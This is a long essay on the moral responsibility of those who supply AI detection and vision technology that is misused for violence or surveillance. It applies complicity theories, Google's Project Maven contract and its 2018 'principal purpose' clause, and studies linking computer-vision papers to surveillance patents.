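Suppose an armed group uses a detection model to find villagers and then massacres them. In one version, the supplier had published the model for anyone to download. In another, it sold the group access, knowing about earlier massacres. In a third, it tuned the model on footage of the villages at the group's request and had partly come to share the group's aims.

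The scores below are illustrative, since nobody has measured these factors. BF and SP run from 0 to 10, and RF and CF from 0 to 1.

| Supplier | RF | BF | CF | SP | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes openly | 0.5 | 10 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Sells to a known abuser | 1 | 10 | 0.5 | 0 | 5 |
| Customises for the abuse | 1 | 10 | 0.9 | 5 | 14 |

The publisher's RF is 0.5 because it acts voluntarily but knows only that somebody will probably misuse the model. Its contribution is small because the group still has to find the model, adapt it and connect it to a drone. The seller knows who the customer is and gives it a working service. The customiser's blame would be 9 even if it cared only about the money. The formula may be too lenient on the customiser because it is meant for secondary contributors. Reagle considers consultants who customise and install a biometric database so that an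 oppressive regime can track innocent people, and classes them as co-principals, who commit the wrong themselves.

The formula also applies to the two labs that published identical detectors for opposite reasons. The rescue lab's blame is 0.5, the same as the publisher's in the table. If the militia lab has a shared purpose of 10, its blame is 0.5 + (0.5 × 10) = 5.5, eleven times as much for uploading the same file. So a supplier's purpose can greatly affect its blame, even though a supplier can be to blame without sharing the wrongdoer's purpose.

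The formula's totals are unreliable for two reasons. First, it scores one wrong at a time, but a model that anyone can download may contribute to many. If ten groups committed massacres with it, the publisher's scores would total 5, the same as the seller's score for one massacre, although it isn't obvious that blame adds up in this way. Second, the shared-purpose term leaves out the badness of the wrong. A supplier that fully shared a customer's aim of spying on a neighbour's garden would get the same extra blame as one that fully shared the aim of a massacre, which can't be right. Multiplying SP by BF is one possible fix. Hugo Slim, reviewing *On Complicity and Compromise* by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin, found the framework "a bit clunky" but useful for thinking a case through, which seems a fair assessment of the scores.

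### Wrongs that the supplier foresees but doesn't want

The accounts disagree most about a company that sells to a known abuser but would prefer that the abuse stop. For Gardner, the company contributes to the abuse if its service helps the abuser. Lepora and Goodin would say that the company must justify the sale, and that profit is a weak justification. In Catholic terms, the company cooperates materially in the wrong, for a reason that is far from proportionate.

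Kutz's account is harder to apply, because it isn't clear that the company and the group are doing anything together. Lepora and Goodin criticise him for conflating participating in a project with contributing to it. If you give money to a Boy Scout at your door, you contribute to the troop's project without joining the Scouts. A one-off sale looks more like that donation, but after two years of software updates and calls with the group's technicians, the company would look more like Kutz's land-mine engineer. Kutz doesn't necessarily clear the one-off seller, since his book deals separately with facilitators who don't participate, but the seller's accountability wouldn't rest on a participatory intention.

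This affects how well a purpose test captures complicity. A test of what the supplier *wants* corresponds roughly to shared purpose. The militia lab would fail it, and the customiser probably would too, but the seller would pass. A test of what the *product* is for would also catch the customised detector, because it is hard to explain why anyone would tune a rescue system on those particular villages. But the seller's product is the same general detector that rescue teams buy, so a company can knowingly supply a murderous customer and pass both tests.

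This gap would be fairly small if complicity required taking part in a shared project. But Gardner, like Lepora and Goodin, seems to be right that a seller can be complicit without doing so, because it knows what the customer is likely to do with the service and provides it anyway when it could have refused. A rule that covered this kind of complicity would have to take into account what suppliers know about their customers, as well as what the suppliers and their products are for. The bioethicist Bryn Williams-Jones makes a similar argument about research in *When Intent Isn't Enough* (2026). He thinks a focus on what researchers were trying to do is too narrow, and would also ask who is in a position to notice a risk and whether they are able and willing to act on it.

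### Three common defences

Suppliers often argue that **someone else would have supplied the capability**, which philosophers call the arms dealer's defence. Gardner granted that the world might contain just as many weapons if one dealer retired, but he thought the defence failed anyway. The dealer has to justify his own sales, and he can appeal to the rival sales he prevented only if he sold *in order to* prevent them. A company could meet this condition if it sold the group a limited, closely logged service to keep the group from buying something worse. Few suppliers have that motive, and those that do could probably use their logs to prove it.

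The defence that a rival would have supplied the detector anyway is stronger if only outcomes matter, because refusing the sale saves nobody if the same villagers would die either way. It also carries some weight in Lepora and Goodin's formula, where replaceable help is less central to the wrong, which lowers the contribution factor (CF) without making it zero. But the claim has to be true. If the rival's detector would have arrived six months later, or missed half the people in the frame, then the sale made a difference to who died. A supplier that markets its detector as the best available will struggle to argue that a rival's would have had the same effect.

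Another defence is that **the contribution was tiny**. A detector may depend on public datasets, shared code and years of other people's research, so somebody who fixed one bug contributed very little to what an armed group does with it. Under the formula, a very small CF produces very little blame if the person doesn't share the group's purpose.

An example in *Being implicated*, a 2021 paper on guilt and indignation, suggests that blame also depends on what the other contributors knew. Many people pour paint solvent into a lake after a normally reliable source tells them it is harmless. Adam pours some in too, knowing that it contains a toxin. The fish die, but they would have died without his share, which would have been harmless on its own. The paper argues that we can reasonably be indignant at Adam for his recklessness, but not for the death of the fish. If everyone had known about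 the toxin, we could reasonably be indignant at him for the deaths too, because each person's bad choice would be part of the explanation for them.

Most people who contribute to an open vision library are probably like the innocent polluters. A contributor who has good reason to expect a massacre may be reckless without sharing the blame for the massacre itself. The defence is much weaker inside a company where the sales staff, engineers and managers all know who the customer is. *Excuses, excuses* (2025) discusses how AI developers appeal to this "problem of many hands", in which so many people have a part in an outcome that nobody seems answerable for it. Drawing on earlier studies, it finds that developers see themselves as responsible for more than their narrow role but lack a professional community to which they could submit their choices for ethical scrutiny. If that is right, the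 excuse partly reflects how companies organise the work, which they can change.

The third defence is that **the supplier knew of misuse only in general**. It believed that some users would do harm but had no specific knowledge of a particular customer or plan. A company that knows a certain buyer is planning an attack can refuse the sale. If it knows only that one buyer in a thousand is dangerous, it can't tell which sale to refuse without finding out more, so it has to decide whether to check buyers, limit the product or withdraw it.

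A supplier who knows only that some users will attack can still expect more harm than one who suspects a particular customer. If 200,000 people download a detector and one in 20,000 uses it for an attack, the publisher should expect ten attackers. A seller who thinks there is an even chance that one customer will attack should expect 0.5. The publisher therefore has more expected harm to justify, even though the seller knows more about whom to refuse.

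A supplier also cannot keep its knowledge general by declining to look. Lepora and Goodin's knowledge conditions cover what someone "could and should have known", by which they mean things the person could have found out and should have spent the time and effort to find out. A volunteer who publishes a model could learn very little about the people who download it, but a company that signs contracts, verifies payments and answers support requests could learn a lot. If the company tells its staff not to ask, it is to blame for what it doesn't know.

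### One release or continuing supply

A supplier that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, hands over the capability once, and anyone with a copy can keep using it. A supplier that runs the model on its own computers and sells access keeps providing the capability, and can stop doing so.

That changes several of Lepora and Goodin's factors at once. Suppose the hosted supplier learns in March that a customer it accepted in January is hunting villagers. Its ignorance in January may have been innocent, but from March on it provides the service knowingly. If RF rises from 0.5 to 1 and CF stays at 0.3, its blame for an attack rises from 0.5 × 10 × 0.3 = 1.5 to 1 × 10 × 0.3 = 3. The publisher of the weights might learn the same thing in March, but that doesn't change what it knew when it uploaded the file. It might still have to warn people or stop issuing updates that help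 the group.

Running a service also lets a supplier notice more. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that developers of AI assistants have a duty to know about harms that only they can see, such as a user's gradual slide into emotional dependence over months of conversations. On this argument, remaining ignorant is itself a breach. The argument concerns harm to users and rests partly on the reliance that developers encourage in them. The villagers never relied on the detector company, so that part doesn't apply to them, but the point about access still applies if only the company can see that one account scans the same villages every night before an attack.

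A supplier that publishes a capability to avoid later responsibility is still responsible for choosing to give up control, and Lepora and Goodin treat a contribution as greater when it is harder to reverse. A publisher therefore has to consider before release the misuse that a supplier hosting its own system could deal with as it appeared. It may still have good reasons to publish. For example, rescue teams in poor countries may need a free detector that works offline.

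### Answering for what is reasonably foreseeable

Trusilo and Danks (2024), in *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*, argue for a broader standard, under which developers of civilian systems are morally responsible for reasonably foreseeable uses of those systems, including in war, whatever the developers intended. Someone who throws a rock at another person's head can't escape responsibility for the injury by refusing to think about where the rock will land. But you aren't to blame for breathing if, unknown to you, a machine kills a stranger whenever you take ten breaths in exactly 50.17 seconds.

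They think that conflict use is foreseeable for almost all civilian AI. Armed forces and other groups will use it in fighting, in supporting work such as logistics and intelligence, and in hostile acts short of war such as disinformation campaigns. It may also make civilian systems, and perhaps the companies' staff, into military targets. So civilian developers bear some responsibility by default, and Trusilo and Danks suggest three measures that can reduce or remove it:

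1. **Multi-perspective capability testing.** Before release, panels of non-experts and of experts try the system on the same tasks. For example, a developer could compare how well students and experienced commanders plan a military operation with it. The aim is to find out how much the system adds to what each group can do, so that the developer can make dangerous uses harder.
2. **Watermarking.** Developers put hidden marks in the model's weights and in its outputs, so that investigators can trace a harmful system or piece of content back to the original model. A restricted clearinghouse would let developers check suspicious material for their own marks.
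3. **Monitoring and reporting.** Companies watch for conflict-related use, and a government-led body collects reports and shares ways of responding.

In one hypothetical example, activists notice that someone is using a generative model to discredit an election, and they report it to a clearinghouse. A company finds its watermark in the material, restricts access to the model or changes it, and adds the case to its tests for later systems.

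Under this standard, almost every AI developer bears some initial responsibility, because almost all of them can foresee that someone will use their work in a conflict. Trusilo and Danks consider the comparison with hammers, whose makers we don't blame for attacks, and reply that AI is different because it can strengthen nearly every other technology. That breadth makes it easier to foresee that AI will be used harmfully in some way, but it may make particular uses harder to foresee, and a developer needs some idea of the particular use to take useful precautions.

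*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) discusses a stricter view, the philosopher Luciano Floridi's proposal of distributed moral responsibility. By default, everyone who is causally relevant to a harmful outcome bears *full* responsibility for it, regardless of intention, although other considerations can override this default. The paper then examines whether toolmakers can usually foresee the outcome and have the power to prevent it. Without some limit of this kind, a volunteer who fixed one bug in a tool would by default be as responsible for a massacre carried out with it as the person who ordered the massacre.

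The actions Trusilo and Danks ask of developers are more modest, and they suit some suppliers better than others. Any supplier with the money can test before release. Watermarks in the weights help only if investigators can get hold of the model, and Trusilo and Danks knew of none that existed when their paper appeared. Monitoring works for a hosted service but not for weights on a stranger's computer, so in the election example the company could do little if the culprits were running their own copy. Trusilo and Danks also dismiss privacy objections to monitoring because companies already sell user data. That dismissal is too quick, since a dissident may have good reason to fear both.

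The largest omission concerns customers a company already knows about. None of the three measures explicitly requires a developer to refuse a sale, or to weigh the expected harm against the good. A company could test its detector, watermark it and report the armed group's activity to the clearinghouse, and still renew the group's subscription.

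## Google's "principal purpose" clause and Project Maven

In 2018 Google had to decide whether to keep supplying the Pentagon with software that picked out objects in drone video, a use that worried many Google employees. It let the contract run out. Within a week of telling staff about that decision, Google published its "principal purpose" clause, which it deleted in February 2025.

### What Maven did and what Google supplied

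Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, founded Project Maven, officially the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, in April 2017. The team's first task, set out in the founding memo, was to automate part of the analysis of drone video in support of the campaign against Islamic State.

Drones were recording far more footage than analysts could watch. *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones* (Conger and Cameron, March 2018), which revealed Google's part in Project Maven, reported that the Pentagon wanted software that could detect objects in up to 38 categories. Maven also let the Pentagon track individuals as they came and went. The project's director, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, told OTH Journal (2018) that the first algorithms would go to special operations units in Africa, followed by versions for the larger MQ-1 and MQ-9 drones and then one for Gorgon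 Stare, the camera system that can watch a whole city.

Accounts of Google's contribution differ. The company told Conger and Cameron that it was providing tools from TensorFlow, its open-source machine-learning library, to help recognize objects in unclassified data. It said the technology flagged images for human review and was "for non-offensive uses only".

Google must have supplied more than free tools, because the Pentagon could have downloaded those without a contract. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) reported that Google was to receive $15 million over 18 months through an intermediary, ECS Federal, and that its sales staff expected the programme to grow to $250 million a year. An internal timeline recorded a visit to Beale Air Force Base in October 2017 to meet the analysts who would use the software. It also described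 Google engineers working continually with the military to improve the product, including its user interface. The EFF, a digital rights group, inferred from a staff letter that Google was lending the Pentagon engineers and expertise. So Google was probably supplying both general tools and custom work, though its public statement mentioned only the tools.

### The protest

In the staff letter, employees asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the project and adopt a policy of never building "warfare technology". They described Maven as a "customised AI surveillance engine", according to the text printed by IT-Online (2018). They also rejected the idea that responsibility passes to the customer: "We cannot outsource the moral responsibility of our technologies to third parties" (quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development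 of machine-learning software*).

The New York Times counted more than 3,100 signatures in early April 2018. The total later reached about 4,000, according to *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018), which also reported a dozen resignations and a second petition from more than 1,000 academics. An academics' letter from that May, *An open letter to tell Google to commit to not weaponizing its technology* (2018), acknowledged that reports on Maven emphasised the role of human analysts, but its signatories still expected the technology to become a basis for automated target recognition.

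Fortune (2018) reported that Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told a staff meeting in April that she was sorry the company had signed the contract before having any principles to judge it by. On 1 June she announced that Google would not renew the contract. The company honoured the existing term, which ran until March 2019.

### The 2018 text

Six days later Google published seven objectives for its AI work and a list of four kinds of application that it would not "design or deploy". The second item covered weapons and any other technology "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", wording that is mostly open to interpretation.

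It is unclear whether the purpose test limits the word "weapons". Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, thought that it did, and complained that nobody could tell which weapons Google meant. On that reading, Google could have worked on an interceptor designed to destroy incoming missiles. On the other reading, the clause forbids all weapons and the test applies only to other technologies. Pichai's statement, in the same post as the clause, that Google was "not developing AI for use in weapons" favours the second reading.

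Applying the "principal purpose" clause requires ranking a system's uses, and Google gave no method for doing so. Suppose analysts use a drone to watch roads for nine hours out of every ten and to choose targets for the other hour. Watching roads is the principal purpose by time, but the air force may be paying for the drone because it helps choose targets.

The words "or implementation" widen the clause a good deal. Google didn't define them, but an implementation is most naturally the way somebody builds a technology into a working system. A general person detector has no injurious purpose, but a company that fits one into a guided munition has implemented it to injure people. On this reading, Google could not have defended working on the munition by arguing that the detector itself had no injurious purpose.

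The word "facilitate" extends the clause to suppliers who only help cause injury, but "directly" excludes some of them. Google did not explain how many human decisions can separate the help from the injury before the help stops being direct.

The phrase "injury to people" has no exception for lawful injury, so the clause was stricter than the doctrine of double effect, which permits soldiers to fight. It would have forbidden a weapon that injured enemy soldiers even if the weapon spared every civilian. The clause was also narrow, since a system that helped a government imprison its critics would not injure them in the ordinary sense. Google's list had separate items for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" and for technologies whose purpose violated international law and human rights.

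### A weighing test beside the purpose test

A project that passed the purpose test could still be ruled out under the first item on the list, which excluded technologies likely to cause "overall harm". Where there was a material risk of harm, Google would go ahead only if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks, and would add safety constraints. In its first objective, it also promised to consider "foreseeable risks and downsides".

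Under the seventh objective, Google listed four factors for evaluating likely uses:

- the technology's primary purpose and likely use, including how easily someone could adapt it to a harmful use
- whether the technology was unique or generally available
- the scale of its impact
- whether Google was providing general-purpose tools, integrating tools for a customer, or developing custom solutions

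The first factor mixes purpose with capability, because adaptability depends on what a system can do. The second gives some weight to the arms dealer's defence that somebody else would have supplied the technology. The last factor is close to what Lepora and Goodin call contribution.

So the objection that purpose-based rules ignore foreseeable misuse applies to the injury clause on its own, not to the whole document. But the document gave no one outside Google a role in weighing benefits against harms. Google would proceed where "we believe" the benefits were large enough, and it set no scale for comparing the two. A large enough expected benefit could justify a risky project, but not a technology that fell under the injury clause or the separate items on surveillance and international law. It therefore mattered a great deal whether a project like Maven fell under the injury clause.

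### Maven under four senses of "purpose"

If purpose means the maker's aim, Maven seems to fall outside the clause. In a Google blog post on the day the principles appeared, Greene wrote that "saving lives was the overarching intent". The leaked emails suggest that revenue was at least as important, but that isn't an aim to injure people either. The Pentagon, which designed the project, was also a maker, and its aim is harder to classify. In the founding memo, Work wanted more "actionable intelligence" and better military decisions. Neither is injury as such, though some of the actions in a campaign against Islamic State were bound to be attacks.

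The answer is clearest if "purpose" means the system's built-in function. The internal timeline described Maven's core technology as the "detection, classification, and (limited) tracking" of certain kinds of object. A wildlife charity could use such a system to count elephants, so by this standard Maven was outside the clause.

A judgment based on the project's advertised use depends on whose description the reviewer reads. Google called the work non-offensive. The Pentagon announced it in an article titled *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*. *Defense Department Is Using Google's AI Tech to Help With Drone Surveillance* (Vanian, 2018) quotes Marine Colonel Drew Cukor as saying that people and computers would together "increase the ability of weapon systems to detect objects". A reviewer who read only Google's statement would have approved the project,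 but might well have refused it after reading Cukor's.

The verdict on Maven is most likely to change when it is judged by its actual use. According to an official account from Air University, the military collected the video to support counterinsurgency and counterterrorism operations. Trajectory Magazine's *Google to Separate from Project Maven* reported in 2018 that Maven had been operating since December 2017 and that its uses had "begun to include drone strikes and targeted missile attacks". Strikes may still have been a small part of what analysts did with the software, in which case causing injury was one use but not the *principal* one. Nobody outside the military had the figures to settle this.

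When the principles came out, a Google representative told The Verge that the company would probably not have taken on Maven if they had existed earlier. The Verge's article, *Google pledges not to develop AI weapons*, reported that the work was hypothetically permitted because its purposes were non-offensive, but that the representative called it too close for comfort. That caution is sensible, but it means the clause didn't decide the case Google had written it for.

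### Is flagging an image a way of injuring someone?

Google's defenders could point out that after the software drew a box on the screen, an analyst still had to look at the image, an officer had to decide that it showed a legitimate target, and somebody had to fire. Most flagged objects were presumably never attacked. Shanahan later insisted that Maven was not "a weapons project", according to FedScoop's *Google's departure from Project Maven was a 'little bit of a canary'*. The choice of task also suggests some caution. Greg Allen recounted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, before the project began, AI experts had advised the Pentagon to pick a problem in which human lives weren't at stake and occasional failures wouldn't be disastrous.

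The critics replied that the boxes were meant to help people choose targets. The EFF read the public record to mean that Google's systems would flag people or objects for review, and that missile strikes on them would follow in some cases. The New York Times reported, in an article excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, that some drones relied on this kind of analysis to identify human targets. If so, analyzing drone video hardly fits the experts' description of a problem in which lives weren't at stake.

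The clause's wording favours the critics on one point, because it implies that a human decision later in the process can't be a complete answer to their objection. If the clause covered only technologies that injure people by themselves, "cause" would have been enough, so "directly facilitate" must cover some technologies that help a person injure someone. But it can't cover every technology that helps, or "directly" would add nothing. A reasonable test is whether people use the output to select whom to attack. By that test, software that marks a man on a roof for a strike team directly facilitates injury, while software that counts the trucks on a road over a month usually doesn't. Maven's software could do either, depending on who used it.

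Supporters of such work also argue that better recognition makes strikes more accurate and so protects bystanders. This may be true, and it should count in the weighing test. But it doesn't affect whether the injury clause applies, because a more accurate strike still injures the person it is aimed at.

Google's next step suggests that it cared more about its own role than about Maven's purpose. In March 2019, The Intercept (2019) obtained an email in which Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, told staff that another company would take over the Maven work. That company would run some of it on "off-the-shelf" Google Cloud computing, without Google's AI services, and Google's internal ethics review had approved the arrangement. Google had moved from building a custom system to renting out general-purpose computers. That change matters under the fourth factor, but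 not under a test of the project's purpose, which stayed the same.

### The removal in 2025

A later version of Google's 2018 *AI Principles* ended its list of forbidden applications with a warning that it "may evolve". Google removed the list on 4 February 2025. *Responsible AI*, a blog post by Google executives James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, explained that the principles were updated because AI had become a general-purpose technology as pervasive as mobile phones, governments and international bodies had published common standards, and there was a global competition for AI leadership. The two executives believed that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments should work together on AI that "supports national security".

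Parts of the old document survived in the new one.

| | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and injury | Forbidden by purpose or implementation | No ban |
| Surveillance | Forbidden if it violates international norms | No ban |
| Human rights and international law | No technologies whose purpose contravenes them | Work will "stay consistent with" them |
| Benefits and risks | Benefits must substantially outweigh risks | Google assesses whether they do |
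| Custom or general-purpose work | A factor in evaluating uses | Still a factor |

Google thus kept the weighing test and dropped the purpose test. Google (2026) confirmed in its next responsibility report that the 2025 principles still guided its work.

Three US senators wrote to Pichai that the blog post had not mentioned the removal. In the letter, published by the Office of Senator Markey (2025), they called the new language too vague to show which technologies Google would or wouldn't develop, and asked whether the company was already building anything that could count as a weapon. AFP noted in Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) that Pichai had attended President Trump's inauguration only weeks before the removal.

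Human Rights Watch's *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons* argued that the reversal showed why voluntary guidelines are no substitute for law. It somewhat overstated what Google had dropped, because the 2018 principles had banned only AI for surveillance that violated international norms, not all AI whose primary purpose was surveillance. More usefully, it noted that although it was unclear how far Google had followed the principles, employees could at least cite them when they objected to a project.

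### What Maven has become

Google's departure didn't stop the project. In 2024 the data-analysis company Palantir won a five-year contract to extend the Maven Smart System to thousands of users at five combatant commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). The system combines intelligence and other data for commanders and speeds up targeting. A Pentagon official put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and at more than 100,000 that September, after the war with Iran had begun (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of that war, or about 340 a day.

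Maven has also spread to work that has little to do with targeting. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) describes uses in logistics, readiness and budgeting, and *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. The Marine Corps opened it to all its commands in October 2026 (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). The next month, the Coast Guard, which spends much of its time on rescues, included it in a modernisation plan (Harper, 2026, *Coast Guard's updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*).

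This is Palantir's product, so its record isn't evidence of what Google's software did in 2018. It does suggest that the protesters foresaw the project's direction fairly well. Today's Maven plainly facilitates injury, on a scale that nobody claimed for the 2018 version. Yet if most of its users are moving supplies and planning budgets, a supplier could argue more easily than before that injury isn't its main purpose. Under a principal-purpose test, adding harmless uses to a targeting system can make the system look more innocent without preventing any strikes. The words "or implementation" might still cover the targeting part, if a reviewer were willing to judge each part of the system separately.

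### Was the clause incoherent, or just unwanted?

The clause was vague about borderline cases, and Maven was one. That is a defect, but it does not make the clause incoherent. Google could easily have applied it to a guided munition or a spam filter, and could have made the harder cases clearer by defining "principal" and publishing its decisions.

How Google removed the clause also suggests that vagueness was not the main reason. Google deleted its ban on technologies likely to cause overall harm at the same time, and that ban didn't depend on purpose. Of the reasons in the blog post, only the spread of general-purpose AI bears on whether a purpose test can work. The remarks about competition and national security are reasons for wanting military customers. The spread of general-purpose AI is also a weak reason to delete the clause. A general model's principal purpose isn't to injure people,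 so the "principal purpose" half of the clause would have let Google sell one to the Pentagon anyway. The clause could have obstructed a sale only if "implementation" and "directly facilitate" still applied after a customer built the model into a targeting system.

Google has not explained the deletion in detail, so any account of its motives is partly guesswork, but this evidence suggests that it dropped the clause mainly because it no longer wanted the restriction. The clause's vagueness probably made it easier to drop, since there was no public record of projects that Google had refused under it and would now have to justify accepting.

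The staff who had won the clause were also in a weaker position. A former employee who resigned over Maven says that layoffs have reduced workers' influence and that Google closed many of the internal mailing lists that staff used for organising (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). In 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks. The open letter against the deal gathered around a thousand signatures, a quarter as many as in 2018, and management told staff that it was proud of the work.

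## Computer-vision research and its use in surveillance

Google knew that the Pentagon wanted its software for drone video, but academics who publish a method for detecting or tracking people usually have no customer. A company may build a surveillance product on their paper years later without telling them. Two studies tried to measure how much computer-vision research (on software that interprets images and video) is relevant to surveillance. One found that 90% of a sample of papers involved extracting data about people, while the other classed about 6% of papers as surveillance research. The figures differ mostly because the teams counted different things, which matters to anyone writing a rule about such research.

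### Following papers into patents

In *The Surveillance AI Pipeline*, Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues (2023) traced computer-vision research into the patents that cite it. Nature published the study in 2025 as *Computer-vision research powers surveillance technology*. The team collected more than 19,000 papers from 1990 to 2020 from the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR), the field's leading conference, and more than 23,000 patents that cite CVPR papers.

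Six people then read a random sample of 100 papers, each paired with a patent that cited it. They recorded the most personal kind of data each document dealt with.

| Kind of data | Papers | Patents |
|---|---|---|
| Body parts, mostly faces | 35% | 27% |
| Whole bodies | 36% | 38% |
| Human spaces, such as homes, offices and streets | 18% | 16% |
| Other traces of people, such as their preferences | 1% | 5% |
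| Unspecified "images" or "objects" | 9% | 13% |
| Only non-human data | 1% | 1% |

The first four rows add up to 90% of papers and 86% of patents. The sample includes only papers that had already attracted a patent, so these shares don't describe all vision research.

For the full collection, the team used software to search the patents for 57 words and phrases, and classified any patent containing at least one of them as a surveillance patent. Patents cited 664 CVPR papers from the 1990s, and surveillance patents cited half of those papers. For the 2010s, the figures were 2,327 papers and 79%. The number of papers cited by surveillance patents therefore rose from about 330 to about 1,840, the fivefold increase that Nature Asia reported. Most of that increase comes from the growth in patenting, since the number would have grown three and a half times even if the share cited by surveillance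 patents had stayed at half.

The word list includes "surveillance", "prisoner" and "facial recognition", but also more general words such as "office", "hand", "purchase" and "recommend". The team checked ten patents for each word and dropped misleading words such as "store", which often referred to computer memory. A patent for a shopping app could still qualify by mentioning a purchase. It is safer to read the 79% as the share of papers cited in patents for which at least one of those patents deals with people or their surroundings.

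Kalluri and colleagues also found that researchers often describe people as "objects". One paper defined the word to cover both things and human body parts. Another described an improvement in object classification and never mentioned people in its text, but the tiny print in its first figure listed "person" and "person sitting" among the classes. Myra Cheng, who co-wrote the study, told 404 Media for *How the Surveillance AI Pipeline Literally Objectifies Human Beings* that this language makes it easier to separate a method from its consequences for people. The wording may also have a more innocent explanation, since the same procedure can train a network to find people, cars or dogs. Either way, a reader often can't tell from a paper's summary that the method works on people.

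### Counting by research task

Acharya, Langenkamp and Dunham (2022), in *Trends in AI Research for the Visual Surveillance of Populations*, started from what researchers said they were working on. Their study, for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), covered about 260,000 English-language vision papers from 2015 to 2019. They trained a model to pick out the research tasks named in each title and abstract, and counted a paper as visual surveillance research if it named any of six:

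- recognising faces
- re-identifying a person in other footage
- recognising what someone is doing
- reading emotions
- counting crowds
- detecting attempts to fool a face recognition system

The CSET team counted about 14,000 papers on surveillance tasks, or 5.5% of those it examined. Adding broader terms such as "video surveillance" and "public safety" would still have left the share below 7%. The team calls its count conservative because it left out tasks that help with surveillance but also have many other uses. For example, removing noise from images improves both security footage and wedding photos.

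The two studies agree that the work isn't confined to a few places. Chinese researchers published the most surveillance papers in the CSET data, but such papers made up about 6% of China's vision research, close to the world average. The patent study found that for 74% of institutions and 83% of countries, most of the papers cited by any patent were cited by a surveillance patent.

### Why one count is so much higher

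The two methods differ at three steps.

1. **Choosing the papers.** Kalluri and colleagues hand-read papers from a single conference, and only ones that patents had cited. The CSET team took every English-language vision paper that its software could identify.
2. **Reading them.** Kalluri's readers went through whole documents, including the figures. The CSET model had only titles and abstracts.
3. **Deciding what qualifies.** For Kalluri's readers, any data about people was enough, including pictures of the rooms they live in. For CSET, a paper had to name one of the six tasks.

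The last step probably explains most of the gap. Roughly half of the vision papers from 2019 involved general-purpose tasks such as object detection, which CSET did not treat as surveillance. Kalluri's readers would have counted many of these papers if they found people in the images.

The table applies each method to three example papers, using the two studies' descriptions of them. *Bag of Tricks and a Strong Baseline for Deep Person Re-Identification* was the most cited paper on re-identification in 2019, and describes a network that follows individuals across six cameras in a supermarket. The other two, from Kalluri's sample, are the object classifier paper with "person sitting" in its figure and a paper on decomposing a scene into objects, illustrated with a picture of an office.

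| Paper | By stated task (CSET) | By what it extracts (Kalluri) |
|---|---|---|
| *Bag of Tricks* | Surveillance: re-identification | Human: whole bodies |
| Object classifier | Not surveillance: general-purpose task | Human: whole bodies, judging by the figure |
| Office scene | Not surveillance: general-purpose task | Human: spaces |

CSET's method depends heavily on authors' wording. "Person detection" is on its list of search terms, so a paper on finding lost hikers would count as surveillance research if its abstract used that phrase, but not if it used "object detection" instead.

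A rule written around CSET's six tasks would cover about one vision paper in 18. It would miss much important research, because the *Bag of Tricks* paper suggested that general methods for training neural networks had done the most to improve re-identification. A rule written around Kalluri's categories would cover nearly everything in a sample like Kalluri's, including most work that could help a rescue team. Neither rule would strictly be based on purpose, because a task such as face recognition can serve different purposes, including tagging friends in photos and finding a dissident.

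### From the figures to responsibility

Kalluri and colleagues conclude that computer vision is a foundation for "a paradigm of surveillance". Their figures alone don't establish this, because data about humans is not in itself surveillance. They define surveillance broadly as gathering or attending to data that someone can connect to other people. By that definition, the Australian firefighters were surveilling the hikers they rescued. Garcia and Katirai (2026), in *The Weaponization of Computer Vision*, prefer a definition that requires actual or potential harm, coercion or control. Their definition is closer to what most people mean by surveillance, but it is hard to apply to a paper without knowing who will use the method.

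Kalluri and colleagues would reply that the possibility of being monitored can make people afraid and lead them to censor themselves. This is a good argument about cameras, but a weaker one about a published method that nobody has yet connected to a camera. *Abstracted Away* (2026), written by graduate students, describes how they changed the way they moved around campus because of surveillance devices already in place there.

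A patent doesn't show that a technology was deployed either, since a company can patent something it never builds, and it can cite a paper only as background. In a commentary that Nature published with the study, Jathan Sadowski wrote that the map of patents reveals close ties between academic research and surveillance by armies, police and companies. The patents support only the more cautious version of the finding in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Wake up call for AI* (2025), that most of them "can be used in" surveillance technologies.

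Better evidence is hard to get because surveillance companies rarely publish what is in their products. Garcia and Katirai therefore looked at 469 companies and research institutes that had sponsored the three main vision conferences between 2004 and 2024. They found that 44% had documented ties to military or surveillance work, and that about 30% of those sponsors did not disclose the ties publicly. This evidence is closer to deployment because it concerns what organisations do. But a single tie is enough for a whole conglomerate to be counted, and sponsoring a conference doesn't show that a company used any particular paper from it.

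Even if most of the "surveillance patents" are harmless, a researcher who improves person tracking can foresee that someone will misuse the improvement to watch people who haven't agreed to it. Some authors advertise such uses. One paper in the sample offered its method for monitoring people in public areas and for "identity assessment for security and safety". A purpose test that covered surveillance could apply to that author, because the paper states the purpose.

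Kalluri and colleagues stress that they counted only uses that authors and patent-holders reported themselves, so nobody can blame the figures on unexpected misuse by bad actors. This holds for the extraction of human data but less well for surveillance, because training a classifier with a "person" class is not the same as reporting a plan to monitor people.

Like the publisher of a detector, that author knows about misuse only in general and can't take the work back. Any duty to limit the harm therefore applies mainly before publication, when the author can still choose what to work on and whether to release the trained model and the data.

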